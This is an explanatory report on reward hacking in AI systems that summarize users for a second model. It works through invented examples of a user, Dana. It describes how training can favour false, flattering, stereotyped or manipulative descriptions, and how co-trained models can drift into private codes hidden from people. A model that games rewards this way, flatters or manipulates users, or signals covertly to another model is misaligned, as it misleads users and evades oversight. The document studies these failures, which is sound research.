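# Reward hacking in models trained to describe users

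## How a model is trained to describe users

Some personalized AI systems use one language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT) to write a short description of a person from their past activity, and a second model to answer the person using that description. Developers can train the first model by rewarding it according to how good the results are after the second model uses the description. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score while getting worse at what its developers wanted the score to measure. A reward based only on later results does not check the description itself, so training pushes the first model towards false or slanted descriptions if they bring better results than true ones.

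Products already condense a user's history into a description and use it to answer. A background process in ChatGPT condenses past chats into memories and shows users a summary of them, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026. The assistant Claude keeps its memory of a user in short files that the user can read, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The reward-based training appears mainly in research papers, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

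### From history to answer

Dana, an invented user, is a nurse who works nights and has talked with a chat assistant for six months. A description of her starts from her user history, which contains about forty conversations and her ratings of the replies. She asked for gluten-free recipes nine times. In March she wrote that she was training for a marathon. She asked for comments on two short stories and gave a thumbs-down to the reply that pointed out a plot hole in one of them. She asked once how to invest 20,000 dollars and accepted the first suggestion without asking anything further.

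The summarizer is the model that turns this history into a short text, called the description. It might write, "Dana works nights as a nurse, often asks for gluten-free recipes, is training for a marathon and writes short stories." Papers also call the description a summary, a profile or a memory. When Dana next asks what to cook before a shift, a second model, the generator, uses her question and the description to write the response. During training, a scoring rule also turns the outcome into a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the summarizer to increase the reward.

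*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the chain as two functions. The first, z = f(s), turns the user's signals s into a description z. The second, y = g(x, z), turns a prompt x and the description into a response y. In this system, the generator's only information about Dana comes from the prompt and z.

A summarizer can write the description once, and the system can store it and use it for every later question. Developers could instead give the generator all forty conversations, but Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* why this works badly at scale. Real users accumulate hundreds or thousands of interactions, which makes every request slow and expensive, and models tend to miss relevant facts in the middle of a very long input.

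The older alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the user. People can't read embeddings. Drawing on their work on LinkedIn's job platform, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* that changing the model that produces embeddings forces engineers to recalibrate or retrain the systems that use them. Text avoids both problems. Any language model can use it, including commercial models that outsiders can't retrain, and Dana could read it and delete a mistake.

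### No correct description to copy

The usual way to teach a model to summarize is to show it many good summaries, and news is a plentiful source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a journalist's one-sentence summary.

No such collection exists for people. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *RLPF*, give this as the main obstacle and add that collecting one would raise privacy concerns. A deeper difficulty is that two friends who know Dana well would choose different facts about her, and which facts belong in the description depends on what she asks next. A developer could have an LLM judge (a language model that scores texts) grade each description directly, but Wu and colleagues object that such grades are subjective without agreed criteria.

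*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures a summary by how well another model predicts the user's preferences when given it, rather than defining a good summary in advance. Much of this research is based on the same idea. The measure is a downstream reward, a score computed from what happens after a model uses the description. It solves the problem of the missing examples by dropping any direct comparison between the description and the person.

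### The training loop

A summarizer cannot learn from a downstream reward in the way it learned its language. Ordinary training traces an error back through the model's calculations, and the trail breaks where the summarizer picks actual words. Reinforcement learning gets round this by trial and comparison. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which works as follows:

1. The summarizer writes several different descriptions of the same user from the same history. Chen and colleagues sample eight.
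2. The downstream model uses each description in turn, and the scoring rule gives each result a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each individual reward. The difference is the description's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the summarizer's weights so that the words of descriptions with a positive advantage become more probable, and the words of the others less so.

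The loop then repeats with other users. In Chen et al.'s smaller experiments, it ran for 2,500 steps over 20,000 users. Wu et al. and Nam et al. use related algorithms that replace the group average with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

Suppose that the reward for Dana is the probability that the downstream model gives to the recipe she actually chose, and that four descriptions come out like this (the numbers are made up):

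| Description | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Dana often asks for gluten-free recipes. | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Dana has coeliac disease. | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Dana enjoys cooking. | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Dana asks about many things. | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Dana cooks for her brother, who has coeliac disease, but she never told the assistant this. The false sentence "Dana has coeliac disease" predicts her choice exactly as well as the true one, and training strengthens both by the same amount.

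Left alone, this loop can drag a model far from normal writing, so developers usually add a KL penalty, a training cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. The full objective is then to maximize

average reward − α × KL(trained summarizer ‖ starting summarizer),

where α sets the weight of the penalty. To compute the KL term, take a description that the trained summarizer writes, divide the probability that the trained summarizer gives it by the probability that the starting one gives it, take the logarithm, and average over many descriptions. The result is zero if training has changed nothing. It grows as the summarizer comes to favour texts that the starting model would rarely have produced.

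Wu and colleagues include the penalty to preserve the model's ability to summarize and to limit reward hacking; Chen and colleagues include it to stabilize training and keep the descriptions interpretable. The penalty does guard against gibberish, but it measures how far the model has moved from the starting summarizer, not whether its descriptions are true. If the starting summarizer would readily have written that Dana has coeliac disease, the penalty for keeping that sentence is close to zero, even if she doesn't have it.

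Developers also have to decide whether to train the model that reads the descriptions. Wu and colleagues keep it frozen, meaning that its weights never change. Chen and colleagues freeze this model, which they call the generator, while the summarizer trains, then optionally tune it on the finished descriptions. When the generator is frozen, the descriptions have to work for a model that has not adapted to this particular summarizer. Chen and colleagues argue that this encourages descriptions that other generators can use too.

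Nam and colleagues alternate between training the summarizer and training the model that predicts preferences from its summaries, and they find that this improves prediction. Training both models also means that a phrase can become a signal between them, with an effect that has little to do with its plain meaning. Keeping the predictor frozen mostly prevents this. Their published summaries read like normal English, so this is a risk rather than a finding. Still, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists mutual adaptation between a model and its evaluator as one of the three forces behind reward hacking.

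### Prediction and approval

A prediction reward is a downstream reward for helping another model predict what the user chose or did. For Dana, the trainer could hide her latest recipe, give the downstream model the description and four candidates, and reward a correct pick with 1 and a wrong one with 0. Wu and colleagues did something close to this with films, books and places.

Ju and colleagues set a harder test. A small frozen judge must use the description to pick out the user's own later activity from a list that includes eight items from other people. Given an item of activity, it must also pick the right description from several. Both tasks are needed because a vague description that fits many people could pass the first, and an odd one that singles out a user without capturing much of what they do could pass the second.

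An approval reward is a downstream reward for how much the user, or a model standing in for the user, likes the generator's output. For example, it could be based on Dana's thumbs-up on a suggested dinner. Some systems combine approval with other goals. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a model infers a user's profile and rewrites the user's prompt. Part of its reward depends on the quality of the inferred profile, and part on whether an LLM judge finds the answer to the rewritten prompt clearer, more correct and more satisfying than the answer to the original prompt.

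Dana's past choice was recorded before the summarizer started writing, so the description can only affect how well a model guesses it. Her thumbs-up comes later, in response to an answer that the description helped shape, so a summarizer rewarded for approval can gain by changing what Dana reads and how she feels about it.

The two overlap somewhat, because records of choices often contain approval. Chen and colleagues train on records of which of two responses each user preferred. If Dana preferred praise in the past, a summarizer can earn a prediction reward by noting that she likes praise, and a generator that later acts on the note will flatter her.

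### When a high score is a bad sign

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) defines reward hacking as any behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The proxy reward is what training optimizes, and the true reward is what developers would be happy to optimize if they could. Wang and colleagues connect reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

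Ju and colleagues warn that training a summarizer on their ranking reward without limiting length leads to profiles padded with generic text, because a profile that mentions everything makes any later activity look plausible. They added a penalty for length.

Whether the sentence about coeliac disease counts as reward hacking depends on what the developers wanted. If they only wanted to predict recipes, it is a harmless error. If Dana will read the description, or a generator will use it when she asks about a stomach ache, then the description also had to be true, and the reward did not measure that.

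Sycophancy is a narrower failure in which the model agrees with, praises or defers to the user when it should correct or doubt them. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three necessary conditions: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift compromises truthfulness, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Suppose Dana writes that her story is ready for a publisher, but the plot has a hole. A reply that agrees and leaves out the hole meets all three conditions. A warm reply that mentions the hole does not, and neither does honest agreement about a story that is finished.

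### Faithful, accurate and useful

A description is faithful if the user history supports every claim in it. It is accurate if it is true of the user, whether or not the history shows it. It is useful if it helps the downstream model do its job. A downstream reward measures only usefulness.

Dana gave up on the marathon in April and never mentioned it, so "Dana is training for a marathon" is faithful but no longer accurate. OpenAI describes the same fault in older versions of ChatGPT's memory, which could still list a trip to Singapore as current long after the user had come home. "Dana is in her thirties" might be a lucky guess, which would make it accurate but not faithful. The sentence about coeliac disease is neither faithful nor accurate, but it is still useful, at least for choosing recipes.

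The first half of this distinction comes from research on news. Maynez and colleagues found that one model had correctly added the year 2016 to a summary of an article about a London mayoral election, though the article did not give the year. They argued that unsupported additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary. But in their data, more than 90% of the unsupported additions made by the models of 2020 were wrong. The argument is also weaker for private people than for elections, since an outsider can look up the year of an election but has no such way to check a guess about Dana.

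Rewarding a model for useful descriptions can also make them more faithful to the user's history. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) gives two examples of how the description of a user changed during training. The early versions contained speculation and traits that the history barely supported, while the later ones stayed closer to the places the user had visited. Both examples were hand-picked, so they do not show how common this is.

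### Three kinds of bad description

A flattering description rates the user more highly than the history warrants, as in "Dana is a gifted writer whose stories are ready to publish." *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates praise from agreement, since a model can adopt someone's position without complimenting them, or compliment them while disagreeing. The sentence about Dana is praise, but a generator that relies on it is likely to be lenient about Dana's next draft. Dana has already marked down one critical reply, so under an approval reward this description could well score higher than an honest one.

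A stereotyped description gives a user traits based on a group she belongs to rather than on anything she did. For example, a model might write "As a nurse, Dana is caring and unsure of herself with money" when her history contains a single question about investing. Such a description can still earn a prediction reward if it is true of enough nurses.

A manipulative description helps the generator exploit a user's weakness against her interests, such as "Dana accepts financial advice without checking it, so a confident recommendation will satisfy her." Biddulph and Carroll built a test with the same structure. They gave a model summaries of a simulated user's past conversations, one of which revealed whether the user trusted AI. For example, one trusting user had let the assistant grade students' papers with no human review. When the user then asked about a delusional idea, the reward favoured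 agreement for trusting users and a sensible answer for sceptical ones. After training, the model refuted some users and endorsed the delusions of others.

Biddulph and Carroll's experiment shows that an answering model needs little information to exploit a gullible user. It does not show that a summarizer learns to point out such users, because they trained only the answering model and wrote the summaries themselves. The remark about the students' papers was true, and so is the first half of the sentence about Dana. Checking that the history supports every claim in a description would catch the invented talent and the borrowed trait, but not that half-sentence.

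## Theory: when the reward favours a false description

Theory can show that a downstream reward sometimes favours a false description over a true one, and how this happens, but only experiments can show how often it does.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A summarizer's policy is the set of probabilities with which it writes each possible description of each user. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J_true(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

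J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the score but makes the results worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

An incomplete reward can be unhackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a person wants a robot to clean three rooms that matter equally. Suppose the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either always or never cleans each room. Then any change in the robot's behaviour that raises the reward leaves at least as many rooms clean as before. But a reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms.

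The safe case is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic six days out of ten and does nothing on the other four outscores one that cleans the kitchen every day, although it does less work. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, across all policies that may choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant.

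Their argument is easiest to follow for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose a biased coin is used to choose between a policy that is best on both rewards and one that is worst on both. For any third policy, one bias matches its proxy score and one matches its true score. If these two biases differ, tossing a coin with a bias halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the rewards are hackable. For unhackable rewards, the two biases must therefore be equal for every third policy, so both rewards rank all policies alike.

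The theorem applies to a summarizer because it samples its words at random. "Dana often asks for gluten-free recipes" and "Dana has coeliac disease" earned the same reward for usefulness, but only the first is true. Usefulness and accuracy therefore rank summarizers differently, so some change to the summarizer must raise one and lower the other.

Training may still not find the change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition strict, arguably too strict, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never reach either. They also write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

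Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition of hackability as less strict than the one from 2022. The definition suggests a practical test for summarizers, which is to check whether descriptions are less accurate on average after training than before. A summarizer that became more accurate about most users but started flattering a few could still pass.

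### Optimizing a learned reward too far

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known early demonstration of the problem in summaries, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trained the summarizer to score higher on the reward model. A KL penalty kept the summarizer close to its starting point.

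Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against the reward model by training summarizers with penalties of different strengths. They asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

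The reward model had learned a slightly inaccurate measure of quality. For example, it was biased towards long summaries. When people improved a summary with edits that made it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while human judges did so 76.4% of the time. Optimizing summaries for ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, made their quality peak earlier and at a lower level than optimizing for the reward model did.

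Stiennon and colleagues wanted to reward the right thing, which was how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. Their reward model was an imperfect copy of that judgement, and more comparisons and a larger model improved it. A downstream reward for user descriptions isn't meant to measure accuracy, so measuring it perfectly would not make it reward accuracy.

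### What a prediction loss measures

Chen and colleagues' POPI trains on records of which of two responses a user preferred. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the generator implies for the user's actual preference. Chen and colleagues split the average loss into three parts:

loss = KL(P(c | x, z) ‖ P_gen(c | x, z)) + H(c | x) − I(c; z | x).

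Here c is the user's choice between the two responses, x is the prompt and z is the description. P is the true probability of the choice, and P_gen is the probability that the generator implies.

The split comes from one line of algebra. Let q be the generator's probability for the choice that the user made. Let p be the true probability of that choice given the prompt and the description, and p₀ its true probability given only the prompt. Then

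−log q = log(p/q) + log(1/p₀) − log(p/p₀),

because p and p₀ cancel. Averaging the three pieces over users gives the three terms.

The first term is the generator's error, or how far its probabilities are from the true ones. The second, H, is the uncertainty about the choice before anyone reads a description. Training can't change it, so Chen and colleagues treat it as a constant. The third, I, is the mutual information, which measures how much the description reduces that uncertainty. It is subtracted, so a more informative description lowers the loss.

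In a made-up example, half of all users prefer the gluten-free recipe when given two, so the starting uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. The summarizer writes "often asks for gluten-free recipes" about half the users, and 90% of them prefer the gluten-free recipe. It writes "likes ordinary baking" about the other half, and 10% of them prefer the gluten-free recipe. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the descriptions carry 0.53 bits of information. If the generator's probabilities are slightly too close to even, at 80% and 20% instead of 90% and 10%, its error is 0.05 bits. The loss is then 0.05 + 1 − 0.53 = 0.52 bits.

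Now the summarizer replaces "often asks for gluten-free recipes" with "has coeliac disease" for every user in the first half. The same users still share the same text, so the text still carries 0.53 bits. Even swapping the two original descriptions, which would make all of them wrong, would leave the information unchanged. Mutual information depends on which users get which text, not on what the text means.

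A description's meaning affects the loss only through the generator's error. Swapping the two descriptions would lead a generator that reads English in the ordinary way to recommend the wrong recipes, and its error would rise sharply. The loss therefore penalises descriptions that mislead the generator, but not falsehoods that improve its guesses. Suppose the generator implies 80% after reading about a habit and 90% after reading about a disease, because a diagnosis is a stronger reason to avoid gluten. For the first half of the users, the false description then lowers the loss from 0.52 to 0.47 bits. Training favours it because the exaggeration corrects for the generator's underestimate.

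The summarizer influences the generator's error as well as the information, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the objective alone does not rule out descriptions tailored to the generator used in training. The loss also neither rewards a true statement nor penalizes a false one if the statement has no bearing on the user's choices.

### Flattery under an approval reward

An approval reward can favour a false description even more directly, as in this example with invented probabilities. Dana, who has asked about investing once, asks about it again. An accurate description is "Dana is a beginner at investing", and a false but flattering one is "Dana is a sophisticated thinker about money". Given the first, the generator explains the basics, and Dana approves of the answer with probability 0.60. Given the second, it treats her as an equal and compliments her question, and she approves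 with probability 0.72.

Training with GRPO samples a group of descriptions, and this group happens to contain two of each kind. The average reward is

(0.60 + 0.60 + 0.72 + 0.72) / 4 = 0.66.

Each accurate description has an advantage of −0.06 and each flattering one +0.06, so the update makes flattery more probable. The group average changes with the mix but always lies between 0.60 and 0.72, so the update favours flattery in every group that contains both kinds.

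Real feedback is noisier, since Dana gives either a thumbs-up or nothing. If she rates one answer of each kind independently, the flattering description wins 29% of the time, the accurate one wins 17%, and the rest are ties. This noise slows the model's drift towards flattery but doesn't reverse it.

A KL penalty limits the drift but doesn't reverse it either. With only these two descriptions to choose from, the full objective is highest when

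flattering share / accurate share = (starting flattering share / starting accurate share) × e^(0.12/α),

where 0.12 is the gap in approval and α is the weight of the penalty. If the starting summarizer flatters Dana one time in ten, a weight of 0.05 lets flattery rise to 55% of descriptions. A weight of 0.02 lets it rise to 98%. At any finite weight, the trained summarizer flatters more than the starting one did.

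This result depends on which description earns more approval. If Dana couldn't follow an answer written for an experienced investor, her approval might fall to 0.50, and the same algorithm would favour the accurate description. Rewarding approval favours accuracy when a false description quickly leads to an answer that annoys the user. It fails to do so when the user enjoys the answer and is harmed later, for example when Dana loses money a year after giving her thumbs-up.

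### Stereotypes under a prediction reward

A reward that only measures prediction can favour a stereotype, whereas flattery is rewarded only if the user enjoys it. In another invented example, 70% of nurses prefer savings accounts to shares, and the summarizer must describe each nurse's preference. Each nurse's history contains one clue, such as an old question about money, that points to the right preference 65% of the time.

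When the clue points to shares, the chance that the nurse still prefers savings accounts is

(0.70 × 0.35) / (0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.65) = 0.245 / 0.44 ≈ 0.56.

When it points to savings accounts, the chance is 0.455 / 0.56 ≈ 0.81. Savings accounts are the better bet in both cases.

| | Clue points to savings accounts | Clue points to shares |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nurses | 56% | 44% |
| Chance of preferring savings accounts | 0.81 | 0.56 |
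| Best guess under a right-or-wrong reward | savings accounts | savings accounts |
| Best probability under a log-score | 0.81 | 0.56 |

A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The summarizer earns 0.70 on average by writing "prefers savings accounts" about every nurse, and only 0.65 by following each nurse's own clue. Training therefore favours ignoring the clue, which makes the descriptions wrong for the 30% of nurses who differ from their group.

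The same thing happens whenever the reliability of the personal evidence is below the majority's share of the group, which is 70% here. It is most likely to happen to users with short histories. Two independent clues that both point to shares would lower the chance that the user prefers savings accounts to about 0.40, and the best guess would change to shares.

With a log-score, the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. The average reward is highest when the reported probabilities are correct, so reporting 0.81 and 0.56 scores better than reporting 0.70 for everyone. The averages are about −0.57 and −0.61 respectively, using natural logarithms. Chen and colleagues and Nam and colleagues both use rewards of this kind.

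This removes an incentive to ignore personal evidence, but the group still has an influence. A nurse whose history points to shares still gets a 56% chance of preferring savings accounts, which is the right probability given the evidence, though she might object to it. The downstream model also produces the probability, so the description has to convey the difference in words, perhaps with "probably" in one case and "possibly" in the other. If people later read "probably prefers savings accounts" as a fact about Dana, they will miss the uncertainty. Audits are needed to find out whether real systems write stereotyped descriptions.

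### Instructions written as descriptions

The description is part of the generator's prompt, and language models follow instructions in their prompts. The summarizer can therefore raise its reward by putting instructions in the description. For example, "Dana appreciates confident answers without caveats" looks like a fact about Dana, but it has much the same effect as the command "leave out the caveats."

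Such a sentence can improve the summarizer's score without containing any information about the user. If the summarizer adds "values clear, well-organized answers" to every description, that text has no mutual information with anyone's choices, because it is the same for everyone. But it may still bring the generator's probabilities closer to what most people choose, which reduces the first term in Chen and colleagues' loss. The benefit is more obvious under an approval reward, since clearer answers please almost everybody.

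A user description that works as a set of instructions is often harmless, and sometimes it is what the developers wanted. Some of the descriptions that Chen and colleagues' summarizer learned to write are lists of instructions, such as "Use technical accuracy and technical jargon." These instructions are neither true nor false, so they can't be checked for accuracy. They become a problem when they change the substance of the answer. For example, "Acknowledge user expertise," from the same list, suits the expert whose history produced it but would be flattery in a beginner's description.

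### Private codes between models

When the summarizer and its reader train together, as they do in Nam and colleagues' system, a phrase can become a signal between them. Researchers use the term "language drift" for the shift away from ordinary language under such training. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) argues that drift is to be expected when the reward measures something other than language. Lee and colleagues connected two translation models, with the first translating a text into an intermediate language and the second translating the result into the final language. The first model learned only from the quality of the final translation, and its intermediate text drifted dramatically. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern in dialogue agents, which slowly lose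 the grammar and meaning of natural language as they learn to complete tasks.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) reports the clearest experiment relevant to user descriptions. A speaker model saw two pictures and wrote a message about one of them. A listener model read the message and picked a picture, and both models received a reward if the pick was correct. The two models trained together, and then people took the listener's place.

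| Speaker | Correct picks by the listener model | Correct picks by people |
|---|---|---|
| Invents its own language | 98% | 50% |
| Starts from English captions, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Starts from English captions, with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Writes English captions, no reward training | 77% | 78% |

People's 50% accuracy is what guessing between two pictures would give, so they understood nothing of the invented language. The KL penalty made the fine-tuned speaker easier to understand, but people still did worse with its captions than with the captions from before reward training.

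Lazaridou and colleagues then made the speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so each message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose, people scored 92% and the listener model 88%. When training also changed how both models processed the pictures, the listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener picked correctly. The two models had come to use the sentence to convey something more, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

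A summarizer and a generator could learn a similar code. The summarizer might use "writes short stories" for users who dislike criticism and "enjoys writing fiction" for users who accept it, and the generator might learn to praise users described with the first phrase. Both phrases are true of Dana, so neither she nor an accuracy check would find anything wrong with the description.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study a model that writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and is rewarded only if the answer is correct. They prove that this kind of training sets no upper limit on how far the language of the reasoning can drift, whereas training on written examples does. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward the model could reach, though they do not establish how much drift a good score needs in practice.

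Sullivan and Koller tested three small models on school mathematics problems. Two became harder for other models to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on examples, and separate runs of the same model drifted in different directions. The third model, which could already solve many of the problems, hardly drifted. This is mildly reassuring, because ordinary language models can already write a fair description of a user. But Sullivan and Koller trained a single model that both wrote and read the reasoning, which corresponds to training the summarizer and the generator together.

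Even a frozen generator can produce odd outputs in response to certain words, and the summarizer can find those words by trial and error. Chen and colleagues saw descriptions from a summarizer trained alongside one generator fail with a frozen one.

### True descriptions that serve manipulation

Suppose that developers solve the accuracy problem completely and discard every false description before it earns a reward. The summarizer then still chooses which true things to write. Extending the earlier example, there might be three descriptions to choose from:

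- "Dana is a sophisticated thinker about money" is false and earns 0.72.
- "Dana responds well to praise" is true and earns 0.70.
- "Dana is a beginner at investing" is true and earns 0.60.

The accuracy filter removes the generator's false representation of Dana's abilities. Training then teaches the generator to use information about what pleases her instead, and she gets nearly as much flattery as before.

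Whether "Responds well to praise" is manipulative depends on what the generator uses it for. A good teacher could use the same fact to help Dana through a difficult exercise, but an approval reward favours the summarizer for supplying whichever facts help the generator win approval. A test for accuracy doesn't measure manipulation, because it only checks whether the description is true of Dana and not how the generator treats Dana.

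A stronger filter could also ban sentences about a user's weaknesses, but many of these sentences have legitimate uses. A description of Dana should probably include the fact that Dana accepts financial advice without checking it, because the generator can then explain the risks more carefully. Leaving it out would make Dana harder to exploit but also harder to protect.

### Descriptions that change the user

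So far Dana's preferences have stayed the same whatever the summarizer writes. In practice a description shapes the answers she reads, and those answers can change her. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this influence can make a prediction wrong or self-fulfilling. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies the case closest to user descriptions, in which a prediction directly affects the individual it concerns. One of its examples is the property website Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for.

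Suppose the assistant mentions savings accounts more often when the system predicts that Dana will choose one. If the predicted chance is ŷ, her actual chance is 0.3 + 0.6ŷ. The system first predicts 0.5, so her actual chance becomes 0.6. After developers retrain the system on the new data, it predicts 0.6, and her chance rises to 0.66. With repeated retraining, the prediction and her actual chance both converge to 0.75. "Dana usually chooses savings accounts" is then accurate, but her chance would be only 0.3 if the system predicted that she would never choose one.

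Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare such models to echo chambers, because the new data never give a reason to change the model. Checking the description against Dana's latest choices would confirm it every time.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish between predicting well by learning what people are like and predicting well by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A summarizer trained on old records cannot influence the behaviour in them, but repeated retraining can still settle on a self-fulfilling description, as in Dana's case, although no single round rewards the change in her. Reinforcement learning with live users is riskier because steering them can raise the reward.

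*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this works when a person's preferences can change. In its example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but that exposure makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system counts Bob's reaction at each moment, the best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him. A description such as "Bob enjoys conspiracy theories" would be false when the summarizer first wrote it and true soon afterwards.

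Judging everything by the user's original preferences avoids this incentive but creates another problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep showing them to him. A stored description could have a similar effect on Dana. Once it contains "dislikes criticism of her stories", the generator stops criticizing them, and she gets no chance to show that she has changed her mind.

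Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. In many settings, the overly cautious ones made doing nothing the best action.

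## Experiments with summarizers rewarded for prediction

Three systems provide the most detailed evidence on how a prediction reward affects descriptions of users. Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind built RLPF, which describes people based on the films, books or places they have rated. PLUS, by Nam and colleagues, and POPI, by Chen and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, describe people based on their choices between chatbot answers. Training made all three systems' descriptions more useful for prediction. None of the papers counts the false statements in the descriptions produced after training, but their examples and other measurements allow a partial check of accuracy.

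### How each system computes its reward

RLPF starts from a list of 50 items a person has rated: films on MovieLens, books on Amazon, or places in New York state on Google. Each training set covers between 64,000 and 83,000 people. The summarizer, a small Google model called Gemini Nano-2, condenses the list into a few sentences. A larger frozen model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, reads the summary and predicts the person's next film, book or place from four options, three of which are random. The summarizer receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

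Wu and colleagues add a KL penalty and a term for length:

length reward = min[0.0001, 0.003 × (target length − actual length)].

Lengths are in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the target is the average length of the untrained summarizer's descriptions. Because of the cap, a description gains almost nothing by being shorter than the target, but one 100 tokens over the target loses 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a right pick.

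In PLUS, the summarizer sees a few past examples of an answer that the user chose and one that the user rejected. A reward model reads the resulting description z and scores new answers by how much this user would like them. If A is the answer that the user preferred and B the one they rejected, then

loss = −log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)),

where r is the score and σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for the preferred answer gives 0.88. The reward model learns by reducing this loss. The summarizer receives the negative of the loss as its reward after it has finished the description, and training alternates between the two models.

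POPI does without a separate reward model and uses the generator's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(A | x, z) / π(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x, z) / π(B | x)]).

Here π(A | x) is the probability that the generator writes answer A to prompt x without a description, π(A | x, z) is the same probability with the description z, and β is a scaling constant. While the generator is frozen, the formula measures only the effect of the description. The reward is high if the description makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

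Of the three rewards, only RLPF's is of the right-or-wrong type that can favour describing everyone by the majority of their group.

### Gains in prediction

With RLPF, the frozen model's picks improved on all three collections. Guessing would score 25%.

| What the frozen model reads | Books | Places | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained description | 66% | 48% | 61% |
| Description trained on judged quality | 65% | 46% | 52% |
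| Description trained on prediction | 71% | 56% | 72% |
| Full list of 50 items | 53% | 51% | 73% |

The summarizer in the second row learned from an LLM judge that scored each description from 1 to 10 on criteria that included accuracy. The prediction-trained summarizer also wrote shorter descriptions than the untrained one, averaging 200 tokens rather than 293. A plain list of a person's last 13 films led to slightly better picks (74%) than any of the descriptions.

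Wu and colleagues then tried the descriptions on 19 tests not used in training, and those written after training did better than those written before it on 16. The model's accuracy at naming the cities a person visited most rose from 77% to 90%. The largest fall was in guessing the age of MovieLens users, where the model picked the right one of seven age bands 27.4% of the time before training and 24.6% after it. Training on judged quality instead raised the figure to 34.1%. The descriptions written after training for prediction seem to have kept less of the evidence about age in the viewing history, presumably because it is of little help in choosing between four films. The lower accuracy doesn't mean that they contained false ages.

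The information a summarizer keeps in a description depends on the question used in training. When Wu and colleagues rewarded the summarizer for helping to predict a person's favourite genres, genre prediction improved by 25% relative to the untrained summarizer, but prediction of the next film became 7% worse.

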